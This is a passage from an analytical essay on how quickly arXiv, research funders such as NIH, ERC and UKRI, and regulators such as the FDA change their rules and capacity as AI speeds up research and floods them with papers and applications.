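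Part of the surge was also a one-off, because researchers were registering trials that were already running. At a Japanese registry, registrations peaked around September 2005 and then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. A Japanese government grant scheme also required registration from April 2007, but monthly registrations stayed low for another year.

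The 13 biochemical journals had used the same power over authors to stop preprints in 1966, and they succeeded as quickly as the journals that promoted registration. In both cases, editors needed about a year or less once they had agreed among themselves. Preprints seemed to threaten the journals' income and standing, while the burden of registration fell on others. That difference explains more of the decades of delay in the table than the time needed to draft or announce a rule.

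### Four new rules in eleven months

The preprint server arXiv has changed its rules much faster than the journals did in the twentieth century. It now takes papers in mathematics, computer science and several other fields as well as physics. Volunteer moderators with expertise in the field check before a paper appears that it is serious research and belongs in the category its author chose. They don't review it in detail as a journal's referees would.

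| Month | Submissions | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | |
| October 2025 | | Surveys and position papers in computer science must first pass peer review |
| January 2026 | | Newcomers need the endorsement of an established author |
| March 2026 | over 30,000 | |
| May 2026 | | One-year ban for submitting unchecked AI output |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | |
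| October 2026 | 42,152 | Two submissions a month for each submitter |

Submissions to arXiv grew by just under 10% a year between September 2016 and September 2024, then by 40% a year over the next two years. In September 2026 they also generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, or more than one for every five submissions, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of its latest rule.

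The first of the four new rules, set out in *Attention Authors* (2025), covered papers that review a field or argue for a position. Since October 31, 2025, authors have had to show that a journal or conference accepted such a paper after peer review. The change was mostly stricter enforcement of old rules. AI can write these papers especially easily because they need no new results. The computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, according to an arXiv press release that 404 Media quoted.

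That reduces moderators' workload by sending the work to reviewers elsewhere, but readers have to wait because journal review usually takes months. In a field that AI is speeding up, a survey may be partly out of date by the time it appears on arXiv after six months of journal review.

The second rule, in force since January 21, 2026, requires newcomers to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Before then, an email address from a university or similar institution was enough for a first submission. Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, told the science reporter Nicola Jones (2026) that fraudulent submissions were rising and that AI had generated a large fraction of them. He said the rule was meant mainly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. It also makes submitting harder for honest beginners who don't know an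 established author, and adds work for the authors they ask.

The third rule, from May 2026, punishes authors who submit AI output without checking it. They are banned for a year if arXiv finds "incontrovertible evidence" of this, such as references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the AI system to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, a journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this restriction usually ends after three such papers. The rule added only the penalty, since authors were already responsible for everything in their papers.

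Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could apply the penalty widely. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he cited an estimate that authors would post thousands of papers with invented references on arXiv each year. The researchers who made that estimate, including Ginsparg, had found nearly 150,000 such references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Staff must judge every case and answer every appeal. If only one in a hundred of October's submissions contained clear evidence, they would face more than 400 cases in a month. Richardson argued that careless authors would have little reason to stop if staff pursued just a few cases.

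arXiv also requires authors to disclose significant use of AI, but compliance is much harder to check than whether a paper's references are invented. An author who uses AI to write a paper, checks the references and deletes the leftover notes may leave nothing for a moderator to find. A server can write a disclosure rule quickly, but compliance depends almost entirely on authors' honesty.

In some fields arXiv now has power over authors similar to what journals had in 2005, since a paper there can itself bring status, as Richardson noted about computer science. But the journals' rule was easier to enforce, because a moderator can't tell whether an author has checked a paper as easily as an editor could see a registration date. Three of the four new rules were in force by May, and submissions still rose by up to a third between March and September.

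### The dispute over the cap

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Moderators had always been able to limit unusually productive authors, but they had rarely needed to because writing a paper took time, a limit that AI has removed. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

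The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) published a long objection the next day. She argues that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteers can spare, when it should depend on how much science is being done. Researchers whose AI agents run analyses overnight can get from a question to a result in days. They will reach the limit first, and they are often the people she most wants to see working in the open.

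She also thinks the cap is poorly targeted. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while other categories roughly doubled, yet the limit is the same for every category. It applies to the person who submits a paper and not to the co-authors, so a business that sells fake papers can submit them under different names. But a laboratory that finishes three papers at once, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis, has to wait or find someone else to submit. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which gives authors a reason to hold back anything unusual. And arXiv has not said what would lead it to lift the cap.

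arXiv's main defence is fairness. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement, which Gault (2026) quotes, that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many poor papers and using up much of the moderators' time. Good papers could then be "delayed for days or weeks". He was describing a queue, in which each weak paper makes every author behind it wait. Boboris also reports more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers.

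Avasthi replies that small pieces of work are often worth sharing. A failed experiment or a single figure with its data can save another laboratory months. But readers have to find such pieces first, and arXiv's moderators have to look at each one even if nobody reads it.

Her objection about the amount of science is so far stronger in principle than in practice. At two submissions a month each, a laboratory with five people who can submit may send in 120 papers a year. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round the limit by rotating who submits. The cap mostly restricts people who work alone with AI, and there will be more of them as the tools improve. But because names are easy to rotate, the cap is also a weak defence against the authors arXiv is most worried about.

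The first month's figures fit that reading. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4% more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of just under 3% over the previous two years, so there was no sign of a slowdown. One month is weak evidence, since submissions vary with the season, and the total doesn't show whether the most prolific authors submitted less. The cap may have spread moderators' time more fairly without reducing the total.

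Avasthi would prefer arXiv to handle the volume with software. Papers submitted with their data, code and a record of how the authors produced them would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. arXiv already uses software to flag suspect papers. Sigurðsson says finding tools is less difficult than testing and deploying them, because they go out of date as AI changes and authors adapt. A checking program that takes six months to introduce and works for a year helps much less than its test results suggest.

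### Too little time for too many papers

Of the three kinds of slowness, capacity is the one that limits arXiv. It changes its rules quickly, with four changes in eleven months, partly because it doesn't need the agreement of rival journals or a legislature. Processing time has grown for some authors, mainly because extra submissions have lengthened the queue. Without them, a good paper would appear about as quickly as it used to.

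The queue formula shows how suddenly a backlog can start. If the moderators had been using half their available time in September 2024, and neither their number nor their speed had changed since, they would have reached 98% of capacity by September 2026. In October they would have been at 102%, and about 1,000 papers would have joined the backlog that month. The starting figure of one half is invented, but the example shows how a system can absorb most of a doubling of its workload with little visible strain and then fall behind within a few weeks.

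Sigurðsson similarly says that rejection rates have risen, and that the number of papers moderators or software hold back for a closer look has risen even faster. Those papers take the most time, so the load on moderators has probably grown faster than the number of submissions, and the 98% in the example may be too low.

If submissions keep growing by 40% a year, arXiv will need to add two moderators a year for every five it has, or cut the time each paper takes by almost 30% a year. Recruiting that fast is difficult because moderators are unpaid and must hold an advanced degree in the field they check. arXiv now sends survey papers, and authors returning from a ban, to journals and conferences, but these can't easily take over the work. They also depend on volunteers, often the same people, and editors were already having trouble finding reviewers before these papers arrived.

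## How quickly do funding bodies change?

Funders rely on volunteer reviewers, as journals and arXiv do, but they also have a fixed budget. An online journal can publish more papers if it receives twice as many good ones, but a funder in the same position has to turn down more good applications unless its budget grows. Faster decisions would help applicants but would not increase the number of grants.

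### From deadline to money at the NIH

The R01 is the standard NIH grant for a single research project. *Overview of R01 Process*, an older guide from NIAID, the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, advises applicants to allow at least three and a half months to prepare: two months to plan and write, one to collect comments and two weeks for checks.

New R01 applications are due on February 5, June 5 and October 5, so anyone who just misses a deadline waits four months for the next. Staff check each application and assign it to one of the NIH's institutes. A panel of outside scientists scores it four or five months after the deadline, and most applications reach the institute's advisory council about seven months after it, according to NIAID's *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council*. The council makes recommendations, and the institute's director decides. The months below come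 from NIH's *Standard Due Dates*.

| Step | February deadline | June deadline | October deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel scores the application | June–July | October–November | February–March |
| Advisory council meets | August or October | January | May |
| Earliest start | September or December | April | July |
| Months from deadline to start | 7 or 10 | 10 | 9 |

Many projects start later than this. After the council meets, staff work out how much money is left, check for conflicts of interest and overlap with other grants, and weigh the application against the rest of the institute's research. Decisions often come in batches. Unsuccessful applicants generally get an automatic message about 14 months after the council date, according to NIH's *Why Does It Take Time After Advisory Council* (2026). That is about 21 months after the deadline, although applicants with poor scores can usually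 tell much sooner. Someone who applies in February, scores badly in the summer and reapplies in November can start the following July at the earliest, 17 months after the first deadline.

This calendar suits work that takes years. Suppose a team spends three and a half months on its application, starts work ten months after the deadline and finishes three years later. It gets its result 49.5 months after it starts writing the application. If AI cuts the three years to one month, the total falls to 14.5 months, so a 36-fold speedup in the research produces the result only 3.4 times as fast. If AI also cut the time spent on the application to a week, the result would come 4.4 times as fast.

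A research plan can also go out of date during the wait for funding. On a calendar like the NIH's, a mathematician who applied in June 2026 for money to work on the Navier–Stokes problem would have seen OpenAI solve it in September, before the panel met in October. Established laboratories can often start new work with money they already have, so the wait is worst for newcomers and people between grants.

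Britain's main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), decides somewhat faster. In 2025–26 it took a median of 194.5 days to decide on projects that researchers had proposed, and 127 days on those whose subject it had chosen.

### Support for new ideas

A slow calendar would matter less if funders backed new ideas as soon as applications reached them. In *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (2020), Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya, who later became the NIH's director, tested whether the NIH funds work on new ideas. They dated the ideas in biomedical papers by when the terms for them first appeared in the literature, then checked which papers had NIH support. Papers that used fairly new ideas were more likely to have NIH support than papers that used old ones, but papers that used the very newest ideas were less likely to have it than papers whose ideas had matured for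 several years. The NIH's support for work on the latest advances had also declined over time.

Reviewers' caution may not explain all of that delay. A paper usually appears years after its authors applied for the grant behind it, and they could not have proposed using an idea that nobody had yet had. The study also leaves out projects that never led to a paper, so it can't measure how many new ideas were abandoned for lack of funding.

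*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, examines the effect of giving scientists more freedom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, funds selected scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants typically pay for a project set out in advance. The paper compares Howard Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, adjusting for differences in their records. The Howard Hughes investigators went on to publish many more highly cited papers. They also published more papers that did badly by the standard of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

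The comparison is careful, but Howard Hughes did not pick its investigators at random. Its judges may have seen promise that publication records don't show, and the investigators also got generous funding and the prestige of being chosen. The study is better evidence for the whole package than for any one part of it. Because it covers an elite, it doesn't show how the same freedom would work for an average applicant.

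The European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up to fund ambitious basic research, seems to have a problem like the NIH's. An analysis of its early grants found that applicants with a record of highly novel research were less likely to win grants, according to Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim*. Overwhelmed panels were also taking shortcuts, such as checking how often other scientists had cited an applicant. New ideas have had less time to collect citations, so panels short of time can end up favoring older ones.

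AI may be strengthening that preference. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the text in grant abstracts came from AI, using public awards and confidential applications from two large American universities. They also measured how closely each abstract resembled work the same agency funded the year before. When the same investigators used AI heavily rather than lightly, their awards ranked about four percentile points lower for distinctiveness at the NIH and about five points lower at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine.

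Heavier use of AI was also associated with about a four-percentage-point higher chance of NIH funding, but with no detectable difference at the NSF. Standardised prose does not seem to explain the loss of distinctiveness, because abstracts from 2021 scored almost the same after AI rewrote them. But investigators may use AI more often for their safer projects, and Qian and colleagues don't claim that AI caused either pattern.

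### Lotteries and new agencies

The microbiologists Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall proposed that reviewers weed out the weak applications and a lottery pick the winners from the rest. This spares panels from ranking applications they can't really tell apart, and gives an unusual idea the same chance as a fashionable one once both have qualified.

New Zealand's Health Research Council was an early user of lotteries, which it used to award small grants for exploratory projects. The Swiss National Science Foundation, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy later tried their own versions. The Swiss version uses chance only to separate applications of about equal merit near the cut-off. Lotteries have spread slowly among large funders. LSE's *Fundable but not funded* (2016) called for "a bold funder" to try an alternative such as Fang and Casadevall's lottery. Research POP's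 *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) reports that *Nature* was still discussing lotteries ten years later as a possible answer to the ERC's overload.

The software for a lottery is trivial, so the delay in adopting lotteries probably has more to do with funders having to concede that their experts can't reliably rank good applications. Successful scientists have little reason to welcome that concession.

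Governments can avoid such arguments by founding a new agency. The United States did so with ARPA-H, for health research, and Britain with ARIA, for high-risk research in any field. Both are modelled partly on DARPA, the American military research agency, where programme managers choose projects themselves and can stop the ones that fail. But a new agency needs a law, a budget and staff before it can award grants, and in both cases this took years from the first proposal. A new agency makes most sense when the existing funder would take even longer to change or would never agree to.

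A new funder can also run short of capacity in its first round. The ERC's first call, in 2007, attracted 9,167 proposals for an expected 200 to 250 grants, according to The Scientist's *ERC flooded by first round of grants*. The ERC's secretary general said that finding enough reviewers was "not a problem", but the panels still had to reject 97% of applicants. Christian Fleck complained about the result in *Grant contest proves an ill-conceived lottery*, using "lottery" as a criticism.

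### The surge in applications

Twenty years later, the ERC has the same trouble again with its call for Starting Grants, which give an early-career researcher about €1.5 million over five years.

| Call | Applications | Grants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,696 | 400 | 14.8% |
| 2026 | 4,807 | 421 | 8.8% |
| 2027 | 7,710 | 373 (expected) | 4.8% (projected) |

The 2023 figures come from EOC's *ERC Starting Grants*, and the later ones from the ERC, Research POP and Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). The programme's first call had a lower success rate than the 2027 call, although Daily Baltic describes the 2027 rate as the lowest since the programme began. The budget also fell, from €705 million to €594 million. If the number of grants had fallen from 421 to 373 but applications had not risen, the success rate would have been 7.8%. If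 applications had risen but the number of grants had stayed at 421, it would have been 5.5%. The rise in applications therefore lowered the success rate more than the fall in grants did.

Applications to other funders have also risen steeply. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon collected figures from 12 funders in six countries for the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, which implies a rise of about 34% in 2025 alone. Growth over the three years ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme received more than 17,000 applications in 2025, and Nature (2025) expected its success rate to drop from nearly 17% to below 10%.

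Applications also look better now. Only about 5% of Marie Curie proposals fall below the quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years, according to the preprint *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*. A panel that can fund one proposal in ten therefore has to choose among many more that meet the threshold. *Generative artificial intelligence in scientific research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a proposal shows less about the applicant's ability once AI can help anyone write a good one.

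No comparable trend is available for UKRI. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) reports that it decided on 28,866 applications in 2023–24. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) gives a current figure of 16,000 a year, but the two figures probably count different things, so they don't show a fall. UKRI reports very high application volumes for some calls, but not all.

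### How much of the rise is due to AI

The timing suggests that AI is a cause, since the growth began soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI also removes a reason not to apply. When writing a proposal takes weeks, a researcher with a 5% chance of success may decide not to bother, which keeps the number of applications down. Rees argues in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that the effort of producing one more application is falling to zero. If a proposal for a €1.5 million grant takes only an afternoon, it is worth submitting even with a 5% chance.

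But the ERC's jump has at least one other large cause. For the 2027 call, it let people apply from the day they finished their doctorate until ten years afterwards. Before, they could apply only between years two and seven, so the window doubled from five years to ten. If each year produces about the same number of doctorates, and the newly eligible applied about 60% as often as the others, the new rule could account for the whole 60% rise. And since the ERC normally accepts only one proposal per person under each annual programme, AI can only have raised the total by bringing in people who would otherwise not have applied.

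Changes in applications to the ERC's other schemes are also hard to explain by AI alone. Advanced Grants, for established researchers, attracted 37% more applications in 2026 than in 2024, but only 3.9% more than in 2025, according to the ERC (2026). Applications for mid-career Consolidator Grants fell by 2% in 2026, according to Horizon Europe Ukraine's *EUR 673 million is allocated to finance ERC Consolidator Grants 2026*, after rising by about 35% the year before. AI writing tools did not get worse in 2026, so something else probably held applications back. One possible reason is that the ERC bars many low-scoring applicants from the next call, so fewer people can apply after a crowded year.

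Applications also surged before anyone had these tools. Advanced Grant applications rose by 42% in 2020, according to Research Professional News' *Lowest-ever success rates for Advanced Grants “very problematic” for EU’s flagship funder*, and the ERC's first call in 2007 drew more proposals than the 2026 call that caused alarm.

Scarce funding and insecure jobs have also pushed people towards European grants. Daily Baltic quotes scientists who attribute this to national budget cuts and the difficulty of getting funded in the United States. Few of the additional applicants so far are based in the United States. In the 2026 Starting Grant call, the number of US-based applicants rose from 116 to 169, which accounts for only 6% of that year's increase. In Germany, the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation received at least 20% more postdoctoral applications in 2025, and applicants from India and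 China made up the largest part of the rise, according to Naddaf (2025).

An accounting change caused much of the recent fall in the number of scientists winning NIH grants. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number winning R01 grants fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025. Applications had risen, but the government had also told the NIH to pay for more multi-year grants in full at the start, which left less money for new ones that year. Scientists who lost out for that reason have to apply again somewhere, which adds to the number of applications in the next round.

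Nobody can yet say how much of the rise in applications is due to AI and how much to budget cuts, job insecurity and changed rules. Rees and Wilsdon think AI is responsible for a significant part, but Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) quotes them saying it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" the link. The causes also interact. A scientist who fears losing her job has a reason to apply for five grants, and using AI gives her time to do it. For a better estimate, funders would need to record which applicants were newly eligible, which were reapplying and how each had used AI.

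### What funders changed

The NIH (2025) found that, in the most extreme cases, AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. On July 30, 2025, it issued a notice limiting each investigator to six applications a year and saying it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's own ideas. Both rules took effect eight weeks later, for the September 25 deadline. Like arXiv when it introduced its cap, the NIH could make the change without waiting for rivals to agree.

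The limit stops one person from submitting 40 applications, but the NIH expected it to affect few investigators. Someone who used to apply once a year can still apply six times. If everyone did, the NIH's reviewers, who numbered more than 31,000 in 2025, would face several times the work without anyone breaking the rule. The ban on AI-written applications is harder to enforce, and Rees and Wilsdon call enforcement impossible. It also requires applicants to give up writing with AI, which was associated with a higher chance of winning funding in Qian and colleagues' data.

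The ERC already had a tighter limit on applications, so it cut the time it spends on each. Some of its panels now have more than 250 proposals to assess, up from between 50 and 150. Daily Baltic reports that the ERC no longer requires panels to discuss every project in depth. This keeps the process on schedule, but hurried panels are more likely to take shortcuts that favour familiar work.

UKRI plans the largest changes. In July 2026 it promised to cut its median decision time for researchers' own projects to 90 days by 2030–31. Its target for 2026–27 is 180 days. Wonkhe's *UKRI's new strategy* called the plan "quite the ambition" given recent trends.

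UKRI's best evidence that it can make grant decisions faster comes from distributed peer review, in which applicants assess other applications in the same call. A pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65%. The same saving would reduce today's median to between 68 and 91 days. Reviewing capacity also grows with the number of applications, because each new application brings a new reviewer. But applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, and a call that attracts weak applicants also gets weak reviewers.

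Distributed review is one of eight measures that UKRI brought together from October 2026. Others include interviews for riskier awards, a trial in which staff reject some applications without outside review, and "demand management", which means working with universities to limit the number of applications. If universities choose among their own researchers first, UKRI's queue gets shorter, but part of the wait moves to a university committee and no longer appears in UKRI's statistics. Using software to reject applications has gone badly so far. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) described a cybersecurity call in which AI rejected half the applications, and the organisers agreed to reassess them within ten days.

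Reforming a funding body can delay research. While UKRI changed its funding model in 2026, its medical council paused many grant schemes and its engineering council delayed one by about eight weeks, according to the University of Cambridge's *UKRI overhauls funding model*. Setting up a new agency instead would at least have left the existing schemes running in the meantime.

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to go further and judge the researcher and the team more than the written proposal. This resembles the Howard Hughes approach, and it would spare scientists from writing a new plan for every project that AI could finish in weeks. But researchers without a track record would find it hard to compete. American scientists are 45 on average when they get their first major independent grant, according to Mike Lauer, a former NIH official cited in *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026).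 Judging people by their past work could push that age higher unless funders set money aside for new researchers.

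## How quickly do regulators and standards bodies change?

The NIH could limit grant applications with eight weeks' notice because it was setting conditions on its own money. A regulator, however, can act only within the powers a legislature has given it, so if a new technology needs a rule outside those powers, the regulator has to wait for a new law. Even under settled rules, it often has to wait years for evidence, because a wrong decision can injure people.

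### Three years for DNA, twelve for IVF

| Technology | Starting point | Rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, United States | First experiments, 1973 | NIH guidelines, 1976 | 3 years |
| Medical AI that changes after approval, United States | FDA proposal, April 2019 | Final guidance, December 2024 | 5 years 8 months |
| In vitro fertilisation (IVF), Britain | First birth, 1978 | Act of Parliament, 1990 | 12 years |

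In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California joined DNA from different sources, making what is called recombinant DNA, and got bacteria to copy it. Other biologists soon worried that an altered gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory carrying genes from a cancer virus. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match the precautions to the risk of each experiment. The NIH turned that principle into guidelines in June 1976.

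The first baby conceived by IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. The British government waited four years before asking a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock for advice. Two years later, the committee proposed a licensing body and a ban on research using embryos more than 14 days old. Parliament took another six years to put both proposals into law.

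Much of the difference comes from who could make the rule. The NIH could require its grant holders to follow the guidelines without asking Congress, which considered several bills in 1977 and passed none. Britain's Medical Research Council could not set conditions on IVF research in the same way, because it had refused to fund the work that led to the first birth.

The pause in experiments also made American scientists impatient for rules, because they could not do some of the work they most wanted to do until the rules were in place. In Britain, clinics could treat patients without any special law, and researchers had reason to fear that an early law would be a ban. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to outlaw embryo research. The bill failed only because its supporters ran out of parliamentary time.

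The two disputes also differed in whether experiments could answer the main question. They could not show whether a human embryo deserves protection, but they could show how likely a laboratory bacterium was to survive outside the lab, and the NIH was relaxing its guidelines within three years of issuing them.

Still, the table exaggerates the contrast, because it compares guidelines with a statute. Two British medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority for IVF in 1985, seven years after the first birth. The United States never passed a statute specifically on recombinant DNA. Researchers had workable rules after three years for recombinant DNA and after seven for IVF. Since British doctors treated patients throughout, the long wait for a statute probably did patients little harm.

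### Medical software that changes after approval

The FDA's case took longer than the NIH's partly because the agency needed a new law. By 2019 it had cleared several AI programs for medical use, but typically only "locked" ones, which always give the same answer to the same input. A company that retrained its program on new data might have to apply again. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* conceded that the traditional system "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies". This was a real defect by Bennett Moses's test, because a rule written for unchanging machines made little sense for software whose main advantage was that it could improve.

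The FDA's proposal sorted changes into three groups: a company might retrain a program to find more tumours in mammograms, make it work with another manufacturer's scanner, or change its use from aiding diagnosis to giving definitive diagnoses. The FDA suggested that companies describe the changes they expected to make, and how they would test them, when they first applied. The agency would then review the plan once instead of every change. A company that made a significant change every three months could avoid a dozen applications in three years, so the proposal would also free some of the FDA's capacity.

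The agency warned at the start that it might need more legal authority. Congress supplied it on December 29, 2022, in a section of a large spending bill. The FDA published draft guidance three months later and the final version 20 months after that (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2024). About two-thirds of the five years and eight months had gone by when the law passed. The agency moved much faster once it had the authority, but Congress may not have caused all of the earlier delay, since the agency was also collecting comments and gaining experience.

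By then the technology had changed. Generative AI, which writes text or creates images, raises problems that a plan for retraining a tumour detector doesn't settle, because the same program can answer an almost unlimited range of questions. On August 18, 2026, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, how to test them before sale and how to monitor them afterwards. The request drew more than 500 comments with widely varied advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists.

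The FDA took the same first step in 2019, when it published a discussion paper. If the remaining steps took as long as they did then, final guidance would arrive in April 2032. If the agency already has the powers it needs and can go straight to a draft, 2028 or 2029 is more plausible. Even that is a long wait when companies release new models every few months.

### A drug for one patient

The FDA's rules worked quickly for the first patient to receive a custom gene-editing treatment, but they would be hard to use for the hundredth. In August 2024 doctors in Philadelphia diagnosed a newborn, KJ Muldoon, with a rare liver disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood and often kills in infancy. In about six months, a team designed a treatment to correct a single mutation in his DNA, tested it in animals and gave him the first dose, in February 2025. The FDA gave permission in about a week,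 under an existing exception for individual patients with no good alternative.

Giving the same kind of treatment to many children is harder. Each child may have a different mutation and so need a slightly different drug. Conventional approval requires trials that compare groups of patients taking the same drug, which no company could run for a drug with one user.

In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's centre for biological products, and Martin Makary, then head of the agency, outlined what they called a plausible mechanism pathway in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A developer would show that it knew the exact genetic fault, that its treatment had corrected the fault and that the patient did better than the usual course of the disease would predict. If the treatment succeeded in several patients in a row, each given a custom version, the FDA could approve the method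 for wider use and require the developer to keep collecting evidence.

The outline came nine months after the first dose, which is fast even compared with the recombinant DNA guidelines. But an outline in a journal is an early step, closer to the FDA's 2019 paper on AI than to final guidance. The weakness of the approach is that a few successes provide little evidence about rare harms. Regulators may accept that uncertainty for infants who would otherwise die, but the argument for accepting it is weaker for a disease that people can live with.

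### Years of testing, months of review

The regulator's own review takes up a small part of the time needed to develop an ordinary drug. A company first tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals. In the United States, it then sends the FDA its plan for testing in people and must wait 30 days for any objection. The average times below include gaps between stages and come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report by the industry association BIO and two data firms.

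| Stage | What it is for | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, usually in 20 to 100 people | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | First evidence of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | Comparison with a placebo or existing treatment, often in thousands | 3.3 years |
| Review | The regulator checks the evidence and decides | 1.3 years |
| Total | | 10.5 years |

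If the FDA decided instantly, perhaps by using AI tools, the total time for trials and review would fall from 10.5 years to 9.2, a speedup of only 1.14x. Halving the time spent on trials without speeding up review would cut the total to 5.9 years, a 1.8x speedup.

But the regulator also affects the nine years before review, because it decides what evidence is enough. A cancer trial takes much less time if the FDA accepts shrinking tumours as evidence than if it insists on longer survival. The agency formally began accepting such early signs in 1992, after pressure from AIDS patients. A regulator could therefore save more time by changing its rules, and less by reviewing applications faster, than the average times suggest.

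The failure rate of drugs in trials matters as much as the speed of the trials. Only about 8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market, according to the same report. If AI chose better candidates and doubled that share, patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took as long as before.

### What user fees bought

Until 1992, Congress alone funded the FDA's drug reviews, and applications waited in a long queue. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge companies for each application, and the fee now exceeds $4 million. In return, the FDA promised to meet deadlines. It now aims to decide on most ordinary applications within ten months of accepting them for review, and on most urgent ones within six.

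The median time to approve a standard new drug in the US fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002). The Food and Drug Administration had used fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter et al., 2003) concluded that the extra staff mattered more than the source of the money, so Congress could probably have achieved a similar improvement with tax funding.

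The deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in those last weeks were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data, and few drugs were withdrawn from sale. Still, the result fits how reviewers might be expected to handle doubtful cases under a deadline. A regulator that received more applications without more staff would face more of these last-minute decisions, so measuring its performance by speed alone would be risky.

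### The first device of its kind

Regulators take longer to approve new kinds of product. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, the economist Ariel Stern (2017) compared the first high-risk medical device of each type to reach the FDA with the similar devices that followed. The first devices spent 34% longer in approval, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones.

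Stern found that a published guideline on how the FDA would evaluate a type of device shortened approval times, while technical novelty had little to do with them. Before the guideline existed, the company and the agency had to work out the tests as they went along. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be first, which makes sense if they have less money to cover the extra months.

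Slow rule changes lengthen processing time. If AI leads to many more new types of product, a larger share of FDA applications will be the first of their kind, and the average wait could rise even if the total number stayed the same. Guidelines would be a simple remedy if the agency could write them in less than the six years it took to write those for software that changes.

### When the evidence takes years

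A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows how much of a delay can come from the disease. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with high scores.

Enrolment began in April 2021 and ended in December 2022. The first results, in 2023, showed that the software cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. But the people who run a screening programme also need to know how many cancers it misses, and they can find out only by waiting to see which women are diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. That took two more years, and Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

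Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. In groups of about 53,000 women each, that is roughly 82 cases against 93, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial had to be so large because these cancers are rare. With a tenth as many women, there would have been about eight cases in one group and nine in the other, too few to learn much from.

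The trial took 57 months from the first enrolment to the full results. Better software might have found the women and analysed the data almost instantly, but it could not have shortened the 24 months of follow-up. The trial could therefore have been at most about 2.4 times faster without changing its question. Hospitals that cared mainly about workload had a useful answer after 28 months.

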